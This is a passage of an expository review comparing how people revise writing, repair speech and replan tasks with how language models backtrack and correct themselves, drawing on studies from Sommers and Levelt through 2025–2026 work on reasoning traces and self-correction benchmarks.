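In 1987 Hayes, Flower and colleagues described reviewing in more detail. A writer who notices a problem can ignore it, put it off, rewrite the passage or revise it. Rewriting means saying the gist again in new words, which requires only a sense that something is wrong. A writer who revises keeps most of the wording and repairs the faulty part, so they need to know what the fault is. In this report's terms, rewriting is a restart of the passage and revising is a revision of it, but a writer who restarts one paragraph of an essay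 and keeps the other nine is revising the essay as a whole.

Diagnosing a fault seems harder than noticing one. In a 1983 study by Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, 90 children stopped after every sentence they wrote, chose one of eleven evaluations, explained their choice and picked one of six ways to respond. Most of their evaluations were appropriate, but only the oldest group, in eighth grade, usually gave appropriate reasons for them.

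Hayes later changed the 1980s model considerably in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*. He added motivation, transcription (the physical work of getting words onto the page) and working memory, whose omission from the original he calls an obvious oversight. He also removed the monitor and stopped treating planning and reviewing as separate processes. In his later view, revising is writing again, because the writer has to decide on a change, put it into words and type it. This makes it harder to separate producing an answer from repairing one.

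### What inexperienced and experienced writers change

*Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers* (Sommers, 1980) compared 20 first-year college students with 20 journalists, editors and academics. Each person wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers classified every change as a deletion, substitution, addition or reordering, and noted whether it affected a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole idea. She also interviewed the writers about their changes.

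The students mostly replaced or removed words. They worried about repeating a word but often didn't notice when they had repeated an idea. They stopped revising when they could find no more broken rules, such as the rule against ending a sentence with a preposition. When Sommers asked why they hadn't changed more, they typically said they knew "something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. They had no method for finding the problem or fixing it.

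The experienced writers made changes of every kind and at every level, most often by adding or deleting sentences. They said they revised first to find the shape of their argument, and they left most of the work on style until later drafts. Several described a first draft as a way of finding out what they wanted to say. Their task was what VanLehn called an ill-defined problem, because they worked out the goal as they went.

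It is also unclear what these writers count as one draft. One of them might cross out three pages, write two, cross out a fourth and rewrite it, and call the result a draft. The same writer said they could hold only so much information in their head at once, so each round of rewriting dealt with what they could manage. On this account, people revise partly because they can't consider everything at once, much as de Groot's chess players returned to the same move with new questions.

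Sommers asked everyone to rewrite each essay twice, so her study doesn't show how many drafts people would choose to write. The two groups also differed in more than experience. Guislain cites a 1979 survey of 248 first-year students by Susan Wall and Anthony Petrosky, in which 70 percent said teachers had seldom or never required revision beyond correcting errors. Sommers likewise thought her students were willing to revise and were doing what they had been taught.

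Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published a more precise way of classifying changes in 1981. They first asked whether a change affected the meaning, and if so, whether it would affect a summary of the text:

| Type of change | Effect on meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | None | Correcting "recieve" to "receive" |
| Meaning-preserving | None, because the new wording is a paraphrase | Changing "a large number of" to "many" |
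| Microstructure | Some, but a summary would stay the same | Adding the date of a meeting |
| Macrostructure | Enough to change a summary | Arguing for repairing a bridge instead of replacing it |

The study compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adults. The inexperienced students made mostly surface changes, the first two types in the table. The experts made fewer changes in total than the advanced students. When the experts revised the inexperienced students' essays, they made more changes that would alter a summary of the text.

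That last comparison is useful because an experienced writer's own draft may have different problems from a beginner's. In *La révision de texte*, Vigneau, Diguer and colleagues (1997) gave 35 secondary-school students and 8 teachers of French the same four stories, which contained problems at several of Faigley and Witte's levels. The two groups still revised differently, so the difference doesn't come only from the drafts.

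### More revision and better writing

Professional writers say that good writing is rewriting, which suggests that people who revise more should write better. Guislain describes some early support for this from 1974, when Charles Stallard found that 15 good student writers made more changes, and more substantial ones, than 15 students chosen at random.

In 1980 Lillian Bridwell studied how revision relates to the quality of writing. One hundred students in their last year of high school had one class period to write an essay and another to revise it, and independent judges rated both versions. The second drafts were longer and rated higher on average, although 57 percent of the changes were to single words or surface features such as spelling. But one of the least revised essays got high ratings, and the ratings of the most heavily revised ones ranged from the top of the scale to the bottom.

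These results are compatible if revising usually improves a given essay but the number of changes is a poor predictor of its quality. Writers have more to change in a weak draft, and they may have done most of the revision of a strong one in their heads. The experts in Faigley and Witte's study, who made fewer changes than the advanced students, may also have revised this way, but counting changes can't confirm it.

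### Recording every keystroke

Keystroke-logging programs record every key a writer presses and when. Researchers can use these records to see when each change was made, whereas comparing two drafts of an essay only shows which words changed. They can also see the pauses, the bursts of typing between them, and how far each change is from the newest word.

That distance helps to separate revision from backtracking. Suppose someone has typed "The museum opens at nine. It closes at five. Entry is free." and then remembers that it opens at ten. A strict backtracker would delete everything from "nine" onward and type the rest again. Nearly anyone with a word processor would move the cursor and change one word, which is revision because it keeps the work done after the error.

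If the writer notices the mistake right after typing "nine", they have no later work to keep or discard, so deleting the word and typing "ten" is equally good evidence for backtracking and for revision. Changes at the newest word also include typing slips, which involve no change of mind. A total that combines these changes with ones made further back is therefore weak evidence of how the writer was thinking.

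Rossetti et al. combined keystroke logs with screen recordings of four people working on the same business text. Three were graduate students writing in English, their second language, and the fourth was an experienced editor and native speaker. The participants alternated between revising the text and rewriting it, but the students went through fewer rounds of revision than the editor and organised their work on the screen differently. The study had only four participants, and the editor differed from the students in both language and experience, so it is better evidence that writers mix revising and rewriting than that experts do so in a particular way.

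Logs don't show why a writer paused. A 20-second pause before a change to a distant part of the text might mean that the writer was rereading, reconsidering the argument or distracted. Asking writers to think aloud helps only partly, because people are seldom aware of how they put a sentence together.

### Corrections in speech

Unlike a writer, who can go back and delete a word, a speaker can withdraw one only by saying more. Sommers quotes the French critic Roland Barthes, who said of speech, "To cross out here is to add."

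Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, had 53 Dutch speakers describe 53 patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. The speakers corrected or interrupted themselves 959 times in 2,809 descriptions, or about once every three descriptions. One speaker said, in translation, "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue".

Levelt divides such a repair into three phases. First the speaker notices the trouble and stops, in this case three syllables after the wrong word, "left". The speaker then hesitates briefly, often saying a word such as "uh" or "sorry". Finally the speaker resumes, here by going back to "from" and replacing "left" with "pink".

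The speaker also repeated "again to", although nothing was wrong with it. As in the road-building task, the record looks like backtracking, but the speaker may have intended to change only one word.

Not all repairs corrected errors:

| What the speaker did | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 399 | 42% | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" |
| Replaced or qualified something correct but unsuitable | 290 | 30% | "a blue spot, a blue disc" |
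| Hesitated or repeated words without changing anything | 236 | 25% | "Then right, uh, grey" |
| Decided to say something else first | 10 | 1% | "We go straight on or... We come in via red" |
| Became too confused to classify | 24 | 2.5% | |

Because Levelt knew the colour of every dot, he could also count the errors that people did not correct. They corrected 218 of 472 wrong colour names, or 46 percent. They corrected 57 percent when the colour was the last word of a phrase, but as few as 15 percent when it came earlier. Levelt concluded that speakers check their speech more closely towards the end of a phrase. He thought they did this by listening to their own speech, whether spoken aloud or inner, as they listen to others.

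He also proposed that speakers stop as soon as they notice a problem. When correcting an error, they broke off inside the wrong word 23 percent of the time, right after it 48 percent, and later 29 percent. They were much less likely to break off inside a word that was correct but unsuitable (7 percent), perhaps because cutting a word short signals to the listener that it is wrong.

Later work questions the order of these steps. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* measured 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show, whose speech was more natural than descriptions of dots. Many callers began the correction so soon after stopping that they must have planned it while still talking. *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001) builds this into a computer model of Levelt's theory, in which the speaker prepares the stop and the correction at the same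 time.

Speakers who stop to correct themselves nearly always resume at the beginning of a phrase, but this is weak evidence that they follow a rule for choosing where to go back to. Levelt found that all but two of 205 repairs began at a phrase boundary, as did 89 percent of equally long stretches taken from the ends of sentences without repairs. Dutch, like English, has so many places where a phrase can begin that a speaker would usually hit one by chance.

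Levelt found that a repair generally sounds right if the old and new versions could be joined with a word like "or". "Did the man leave, uh, the man enter?" sounds wrong, and so does "Did the man leave or the man enter?" So speakers seem to keep the structure of the interrupted sentence in mind and reuse it. Van Wijk and Kempen (1987), in *A dual system for producing self-repairs in spontaneous speech*, found that this rule holds only when speakers reformulate part of the sentence, and that they follow different rules when they swap one word for another. Speech, like writing, therefore seems to involve both rewriting and local repair.

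### Where the parallel with model text fails

Speech is the closest human counterpart to a language model correcting itself in its own text, since both leave the mistake in place and add the correction after it. But most of Levelt's speakers were correcting their words without having changed their minds, as when they said "red" while looking at a black dot. Only 1 percent of the repairs involved a decision to say something else first, and those concerned the order of a description, not a failed line of reasoning. A model that abandons a wrong approach to a mathematics problem is doing something more like what Schoenfeld's students did than like correcting the name of a colour.

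Speakers may also soon forget the exact words of a mistake, while a model still has them in its input.

Speakers also shape their corrections for the listener. Levelt and Cutler (1983), in *Prosodic marking in speech repair*, point out that the speaker has to make clear that something was wrong, where it was, and how to fix it. One way is to change the pitch or loudness of the new words. An "uh" or "sorry" in a transcript may therefore be partly for the listener's benefit, and its absence doesn't mean the speaker missed the error.

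Many corrections may never reach the listener. In *The covert repair hypothesis*, Postma and Kolk (1993) propose that speakers detect and repair some errors before saying them, and that this causes some of the hesitations in ordinary speech and in stuttering. Levelt's 236 repairs in which the speaker changed nothing could include such cases, but he could seldom tell what the speaker had been about to say. A person who corrects themselves aloud less often than a model does in writing could be making fewer mistakes, missing more, or fixing more silently.

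### Planning a day of errands

A speaker usually knows what they want to describe, but someone planning a day may still be deciding what to do. In 1979 Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth reported a study in which people thought aloud while planning errands on a map of an imaginary town. They didn't have time for every errand, so they had to decide which ones to do as well as the order.

The people in this study moved back and forth between the overall plan and the details, rather than settling the plan first. For example, someone might decide to do the most important errands first and start working out a route to the vet, then notice three minor errands nearby. They might add those errands to the route, or drop the idea of going by importance and organise the whole day by neighbourhood.

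Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth called this opportunistic planning. In their model, many separate mental specialists write suggestions on a shared "blackboard", where any suggestion can prompt another. A suggestion about a single street can change the plan for the whole day, and vice versa.

The planner changed course after seeing something better, even though the route to the vet was good, which differs from backtracking after a failure. Flower and Hayes similarly describe a half-written sentence leading a writer to a new goal. In both cases, the plan is complete in some places and empty in others, so the person is neither simply searching from the first step to the last nor repairing a finished draft. The errands were imaginary, however, and people may change a plan less freely once they have driven halfway across town.

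### What happens to plans on a phone

Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *How do people plan digitally*, followed real plans after people had made them. They analysed six weeks of records from 957 new users of Structured, a daily planner app for phones. These users created 24,265 tasks:

| What happened to the task | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Marked complete without rescheduling | 26.4% |
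| Marked complete after at least one rescheduling | 23.1% |
| Abandoned | 32.0% |
| Still open at the end of the study | 18.5% |

Users took a median of half a day to tick off a completed task after creating it, but they marked 77.6 percent of tasks with a set time as complete later than planned, typically by about an hour. Some of that delay may be the time they took to pick up the phone after finishing the task.

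Moving a task to another day is a small revision, since it changes the time and keeps the task. It doesn't seem to be a step towards giving up. Users never rescheduled 58.4 percent of tasks. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that they completed about 45 percent of those tasks, compared with about 56 percent of the ones they rescheduled. Halder and colleagues don't conclude that rescheduling helps. A task has to be still active for someone to move it, whereas people tend to abandon a task by never touching it again.

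The number of times a task moved is less reliable. Only about 3 percent of tasks moved once or twice, while 38.3 percent moved three or more times. If people were choosing each new date themselves, many more tasks would probably stop at one or two moves. One task moved 1,105 times. Halder and colleagues suspect that the app produced the highest counts by automatically carrying repeating tasks forward, which may also have inflated some of the lower counts.

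How people set up a task also predicted what happened to it. They abandoned 61.8 percent of the tasks they had assigned to a day without a set time, compared with 31.5 percent of those with a time, though only 416 tasks had no set time. Setting a time may help people follow through, but they may also set times mainly for things they already intend to do, such as appointments. People were less likely to abandon tasks they had divided into smaller steps (23.9 percent, compared with 32.3 percent of other tasks), but these tasks were more likely to still be open at the end (30.3 compared with 18.0 percent).

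These users had chosen to download a planner, so they may not plan like other people. An abandoned task also looks the same in the app as one that somebody finished but forgot to tick off. The study didn't analyse task names or include questions about individual changes, so its data don't show whether a user moved a task from Monday to Thursday because they ran out of time, found the shop closed or noticed that another errand would take them past it on Thursday.

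## How language models backtrack and correct themselves

A language model often writes down its reasons for changing its approach, whereas the planner app recorded that people moved a task but not why. The model's reasoning trace, the text it produces before the final answer, can run to thousands of words and include remarks such as "wait" or "this approach won't work". Researchers can easily count these remarks, but the trace may not be a full record of how the model reached its answer.

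Most of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models, because researchers can train them from scratch, read their full reasoning traces and change their internal activity. Companies seldom allow this with their best models. Among the models studied below, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come closest to the strongest models of late 2026, and they appear only in a study of railway puzzles.

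### How training produces backtracking

One way to teach a model to backtrack is to have it imitate a search program. Researchers have the program solve many puzzles and record every step, including the dead ends, and then train the model to predict that text. In one such record, the program has to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22. It computes 96 − 78 = 18 and 22 − 11 = 11, then tries 18 − 11. The result is 7, not 16, so it returns to 18 and 11 and tries adding them. A model trained on such records learns to write the mistakes as well as the returns to an earlier state that follow them.

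Reinforcement learning doesn't need these records. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text found in successful attempts more likely. If attempts that include "that's too high, try 7" succeed more often, the model will write such things more often, even if nobody rewards backtracking itself. But this works only if the model already writes them occasionally.

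Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied which models improve through reinforcement learning in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models, each with about three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using the same reinforcement learning. Both began with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent and Llama-3.2-3B only 30 percent.

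The researchers used another language model to look for four behaviours in the answers:

| Behaviour | What the model does | How it might begin |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result | "Let's verify this result by..." |
| Backtracking | Drops an approach that is failing | "This approach won't work because..." |
| Subgoal setting | Breaks the problem into steps | "To solve this, we first need to..." |
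| Backward chaining | Works back from the target | "To reach the target of 75, we need..." |

Even before the training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. A larger model didn't eliminate the difference, since Llama with 70 billion parameters still rarely backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours mattered by first training Llama on examples of them written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeating the reinforcement learning. With examples that included backtracking, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone didn't help. Examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples that ended in correct answers. Llama also caught up after further training on mathematical web pages selected for the four behaviours.

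This is good evidence that a model needs some tendency to check its work and change course before reinforcement learning can build on it, at least for these two models and this game. It is weaker evidence about backtracking in particular, because the category covers any explicit change of approach, including restarts and revisions. The examples don't have to come from a stronger model. *SkillFactory*, a later training method, rearranges a model's own attempts into examples of these skills before reinforcement learning begins.

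### One long search or many short attempts

A language model can use its computing time on one long attempt with backtracking or on many short, independent attempts without it. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on Countdown with four numbers and on hard Sudoku puzzles. They trained some models on a search program's full records and others on the correct solutions alone. They counted a puzzle as solved by the second kind of model if any of its attempts was right, so this method suits problems where a program can easily check the answer.

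The researchers gave both methods the same amount of computation. This puts long texts at a disadvantage, because a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. One text of 4,096 tokens involves about eight times as many pairs of tokens as eight texts of 512 tokens each.

Independent attempts did better on Countdown, and backtracking did better on Sudoku. One reason is the quality of the search the backtracking models imitated. The program pruned heavily and solved only 57 percent of the Countdown puzzles, and models that learned from it tended to solve the same puzzles after similar numbers of mistakes. Making these models larger didn't help. The models trained on solutions alone found more efficient ways to reach the target, and usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles they solved. On Sudoku, the program solved about 98 percent of the puzzles, so there was much more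 to learn from it.

Qin and colleagues also point to the length of the solutions. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. If each move has an 80 percent chance of being right, an attempt at three moves succeeds about half the time, so a model that starts over after a mistake will probably succeed by its second or third attempt. An attempt at 50 moves succeeds only about once in 70,000 times, so starting over is impractical, whereas a model that can backtrack loses only the work done since its last mistake.

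They tested this explanation by changing the puzzles. In a longer Countdown, the first four numbers had to make a fifth, and the remaining four then had to make the final target. The advantage of independent attempts shrank, and backtracking did better in some comparisons. When the researchers filled in ten more Sudoku cells, backtracking's advantage shrank for the larger model, though the results for the smaller one were unclear. These results support the explanation, but the longer Countdown also gave the model a target halfway through, which could have helped it detect a mistake.

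After reinforcement learning, the backtracking model for Countdown solved nearly 70 percent of the test puzzles, well above the 57 percent solved by the search it had been trained to imitate. The model without backtracking solved over 40 percent on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less. So the backtracking model's earlier weakness on Countdown came at least partly from imitating a poor search rather than from backtracking itself. All these models had 144 million parameters or fewer, while the largest model in the next study has 670 billion.

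### Why correct answers contain fewer backtracks

If backtracking helps, one might expect to find more of it in correct answers. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite. They had four reasoning models answer each of 90 competition mathematics problems 20 times, and counted words and phrases such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "going back":

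| Model | Average count in correct answers | Average count in incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 106 | 269 |
| R1-32B | 95 | 352 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 |
| R1-670B | 188 | 323 |

Words like "but" don't always signal a backtrack, and longer texts contain more of them. Among answers of similar length, the correct ones still had fewer of these words in almost all cases, though not for R1-670B, the strongest of the four models, on the mathematics problems.

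These averages also mix easy and hard problems, and a hard problem can cause both more backtracking and more errors. Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. Every answer to the easy problem contains 50 backtracks, and 90 of the answers are right. Every answer to the hard problem contains 300 backtracks, and 20 of the answers are right. The correct answers then average 95 backtracks and the incorrect ones 272, even though backtracking doesn't affect accuracy on either problem. The real models also wrote much more on hard problems. R1-32B's correct answers averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the problems and 14,400 on the hardest third.

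Hassid and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same problem. In mathematics, LN-Super-49B's shortest answer to each problem was right 63 percent of the time, a random one 48 percent and the longest 29 percent. The difficulty of the problems therefore can't fully explain why longer answers are more often wrong. But an attempt that goes wrong early also needs more repair, so the comparison doesn't show that the long attempts would have been right if they had been shorter. In a further test, a model trained on short traces scored 57.9 percent in mathematics, only slightly better than the 56.3 percent of one trained on randomly chosen traces.

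The timing of revisions may be more informative than their number. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, attempt 60 competition problems 100 times each, which produced 6,000 traces. The same model then scored how clearly each line backtracked. The researchers counted lines above a certain score as backtracks and grouped those that began within 500 words of each other into one burst.

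On the 2024 problems, the first moderate backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones, so backtracking early wasn't a bad sign. Incorrect traces averaged 4.8 bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with 1.9 in correct ones. In the last twentieth of the trace, 21 to 25 percent of lines in incorrect traces were backtracks, compared with 4 or 5 percent in correct ones. Incorrect traces also had more bursts in eleven other combinations of models and problem sets, though the difference was smaller on shorter science questions.

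Late bursts may result from failure rather than cause it. A model that has found a convincing answer usually writes it up and stops, while one that hasn't may still be changing course at the end. The averages also pool all the problems, and the hard ones contribute more of the incorrect traces.

A warning sign would be more useful if it appeared early. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tried a rule that used only the first 2,000 words of each trace to discard those likely to fail. On the 2024 problems, it discarded 22 percent of the traces, but accuracy among the rest was 73.5 percent, hardly better than the 73.2 percent for all traces. At 12,000 words, the rule raised accuracy to 79.4 percent, but discarding every trace longer than that gave 80.6 percent.

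### Asking a model to check its own answer

A trace contains the corrections a model makes without being asked. Researchers have also asked models to review a finished answer. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that such reviews often failed to improve models' answers to reasoning problems unless the models received outside feedback. Some earlier successes had depended on a program with access to the right answers. If such a program stops the model as soon as its answer is right, revision can't lower its score, because the model can't change a correct answer to a wrong one.

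Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found larger gains with newer models, but mainly where an answer is easy to check. In one task, the model had to choose true or false for each variable so that every part of a logical formula held. A wrong choice can be hard to avoid, but checking it only means going through the parts one by one. Three of the results show the difference:

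| Model and task | Right at first | Right after review | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert-level questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

In the last two rows, about a quarter of Claude's answers and a fifth of Gemini's switched between right and wrong, but overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers didn't compare reviewing an answer with solving the problem again from scratch, so some of the gain on the formulas may come from a second try.

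Stronger models don't necessarily correct a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three older models and found that the most accurate, a DeepSeek model that was right 94 percent of the time, corrected 16.7 percent of its errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8 percent and a Claude model 29.1 percent. This could be because a strong model already avoids the errors that are easy to fix.

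The number of errors a model detected also differed from the number it fixed. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent of its errors but fixed only about a third as many as it detected. The Claude model detected 10.1 percent and fixed nearly three times that many, which is possible because a model can solve the problem correctly on a second try without saying what was wrong.

### The same error attributed to someone else

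People often reject their own argument when they think someone else wrote it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models also treat an error differently depending on where it appears. In the simplest case, he placed the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. He then measured the difference as a "blind spot":

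blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it recovers the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors but only 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or even negative.

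Tsui traces this to the training text. Ordinary training examples show polished answers and typically contain no words of correction, while examples for reasoning models typically contain dozens. After he trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot fell by 76 percent. The model improved on mathematical errors even though nearly all the traces were about other subjects, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting errors.

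The test changes both who appears to have written the error and whether the model is expected to continue. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model that has just written "The answer is 3" can stop. Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of these two differences. He also planted the errors in this test. When he instead took errors that models had made and not corrected, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent.

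*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models more easily identified and rejected an error in their earlier reasoning when that reasoning was relabelled as text from outside, such as a tool's output. When asked to audit their own reasoning, they tended to redo the calculation instead. The paper attributes this to a habit from training, in which models get much more practice at responding to other people's text than to their own.

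But labeling a model's earlier answer as someone else's doesn't always stop it from influencing the model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) showed models their first reasoning and answer again, labeled as either their own or another participant's, along with advice. Seeing a correct first answer again made a model less likely to follow wrong advice, regardless of whose answer it was said to be, while seeing a wrong one again made the model less likely to accept a correction.

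A wrong answer earlier in a conversation can make a model fail even when the model doesn't repeat it. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for each question, with or without a wrong answer from earlier in the conversation. When the wrong answer appeared as a confident statement by the assistant, the model Nemotron failed on 102 questions it had otherwise got right, and got 18 right that it had otherwise failed. When a user insisted on the wrong answer instead, the model gpt-oss failed on 67 of the 468 questions it had otherwise got right. It adopted the user's answer on only 19 of those 67 and declined to answer 34.

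### Fixing the fault without fixing the plan

A model can at least learn from outside feedback that it has failed. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models use such feedback on puzzles based on the video game *Railbound*. The model sees a picture of a board and adds pieces of track so that several cars reach an engine in the right order. It submits a complete layout, and a simulator moves all the cars at once. If the layout fails, the model sees pictures of what went wrong and can submit another, up to five in all. This is a simple form of revision, because the model starts with a complete plan and a known fault.

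The most detailed results come from GPT-6.1 Terra, a weaker relative of GPT-6.1 Sol. Its first revisions of 417 failed layouts turned out as follows:

| Result of the first revision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original fault was gone and the puzzle was solved | 43 | 10% |
| The original fault was gone but the layout failed elsewhere | 132 | 32% |
| Any other result | 242 | 58% |

The feedback directed Terra to the right place. The same fault disappeared in 175 cases when Terra saw pictures of the failure, but in only 70 when it tried again from scratch without them. But the cars share tracks, so moving one piece to stop a derailment can make two other cars collide. Terra's success fell sharply as the routes overlapped more, even among puzzles that were about equally hard for a search program.

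Revising was no better than starting again when both used the same number of tokens. At 40,000 tokens per puzzle, fresh attempts solved 40.6 percent of puzzles and revision with pictures solved 39.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting again loses what the model could learn from the failed attempt, but it also discards a layout that may be wrong in more than one place.

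Stronger models repaired many more of their failed solutions. On the main set of 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5 percent on the first attempt and 59.5 percent within five, repairing 58 of its 139 failures. GPT-6 Astra repaired 40 of 161, and no other model repaired more than 8 percent. The models that planned best also repaired best, which was not true of the three older models tested without feedback. Li and colleagues compared revision with fresh attempts only for Terra, so revision may benefit Sol and Astra more than it does Terra.

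### Whether a written "wait" changes the answer

The word "wait" in a reasoning trace may cause a correction, or it may accompany one that would have happened anyway. Inserting the word into a model's output can help distinguish the two. When Tsui added "Wait" after planted errors in models' own replies, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write long traces, rose from 57 to 90 percent, about the same as that of the reasoning model built from it.

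So the word "Wait" can change the answer, at least after a planted error. Every reply in this test contained such an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would change a correct answer. Not every "wait" in an ordinary reasoning trace is useful, either. Hassid and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which suppressing such words made reasoning more efficient.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity directly. In two small models, Tsui measured how that activity differed between an error in the user's message and the same error in the model's reply. Shifting the activity towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of their own errors, while a random shift of the same size generally did not. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

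Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a tiny model of three million parameters to solve Countdown puzzles and to write "BACK" whenever it returned to an earlier state. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether the final answer would be right, even early in the trace. By the end, it ranked a successful trace above a failed one about 94 percent of the time. Yet pushing the activity in the direction associated with success did not consistently produce better answers, which suggests that a signal can predict success without causing it.

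The trace also leaves out part of the search. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen at first wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later in training tried one solution after another until it reached the target. It no longer wrote that an attempt had failed, but presumably it could still detect the failure. Qin and colleagues trained a Countdown model on search records with one step left out, and it solved 124 of 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the model that wrote every step. Models can evidently do part of a search without writing it down, so a trace with no visible backtracking doesn't prove that the model considered only one path.

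### Models that can change a whole draft

The models described so far write from left to right and can't erase. Text diffusion models instead start with a sequence of blanks or random words and improve it over several passes. On each pass, they can use the text on both sides of a gap. Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model from 2025, is one example.

Suppose such a model has the draft (4 + 8) + (6 − 4) for the Game of 24. It could change only the middle plus to a multiplication sign, while an ordinary model would have to write the whole expression again underneath. This is closer to how a person edits on paper than anything an ordinary model does within a single reply.

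Not every diffusion model can revise words it has already chosen. In a common design, each pass fills in some of the blanks with words, and those words then stay fixed. To revise, the model needs a way to blank out a doubtful word and fill it again, or to replace words directly, and it also has to pick the right word to change.

Changes between passes are also hard to interpret. A word may change because the model has detected an error, or only because the words around it have been filled in. Each pass usually starts from the current draft alone, so a model that replaces a wrong sign keeps no record that it was wrong and may put it back on a later pass.

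## Direct comparisons of people and language models

Few of the studies described so far gave people and language models the same problems, so their results are hard to compare. A model working on competition mathematics may change course more often than a person planning errands only because its problem is harder. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used the same problems for both. They also had to measure spoken and written reasoning on the same scale, and some of their results disagree because they did this differently.

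### Thirty problems for people and models

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, and have since enlarged the study. In the enlarged version, 236 people each thought aloud while solving some of 30 problems that needed no special knowledge, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen openly available models each solved all 30 problems once, producing 450 written traces.

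Ten of the problems were story problems with a clear procedure. Ten described a situation to diagnose and remedy, such as a close friend who is engaged in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. The other ten required analyzing a complicated case with ill-defined goals.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored every trace for 28 features. One of them was backtracking, which the study defines as revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning. A feature scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. Longer texts have more room for every feature, so the researchers adjusted each score for length:

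adjusted score = score × log 368 ÷ log (number of words in the trace)

The median trace had 368 words, so its scores stay the same. A score of 1 becomes 1.28 in a 100-word trace and 0.86 in a 1,000-word one. These are the average adjusted scores for some of the features:

| Feature | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
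| Verification (checking a step or result) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation (judging whether the approach is working) | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Restructuring | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

People backtracked about as much when they were wrong as when they were right. Models backtracked and verified more than people did in successful traces, and less in failed ones. In a typical failed trace on these problems, the model seems to have gone fairly directly to a wrong answer without much checking.

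By contrast, coherence was 44 percent lower in failed human transcripts than in successful ones, but only about 9 percent lower in failed model traces. People who got the answer wrong also spent more of their reasoning on monitoring and managing it (25 percent, compared with 17 percent), and some said they weren't good at this type of problem. A listener can often tell when a person is struggling, but a failed model trace may read as smoothly as a successful one.

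Some of the gap in human coherence may come from the marking. GPT-4.1 also marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. For problems with no single right answer, the reference is a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an answer counts as correct only if it is at least as good. A sensible spoken answer could therefore be marked wrong because it rambles.

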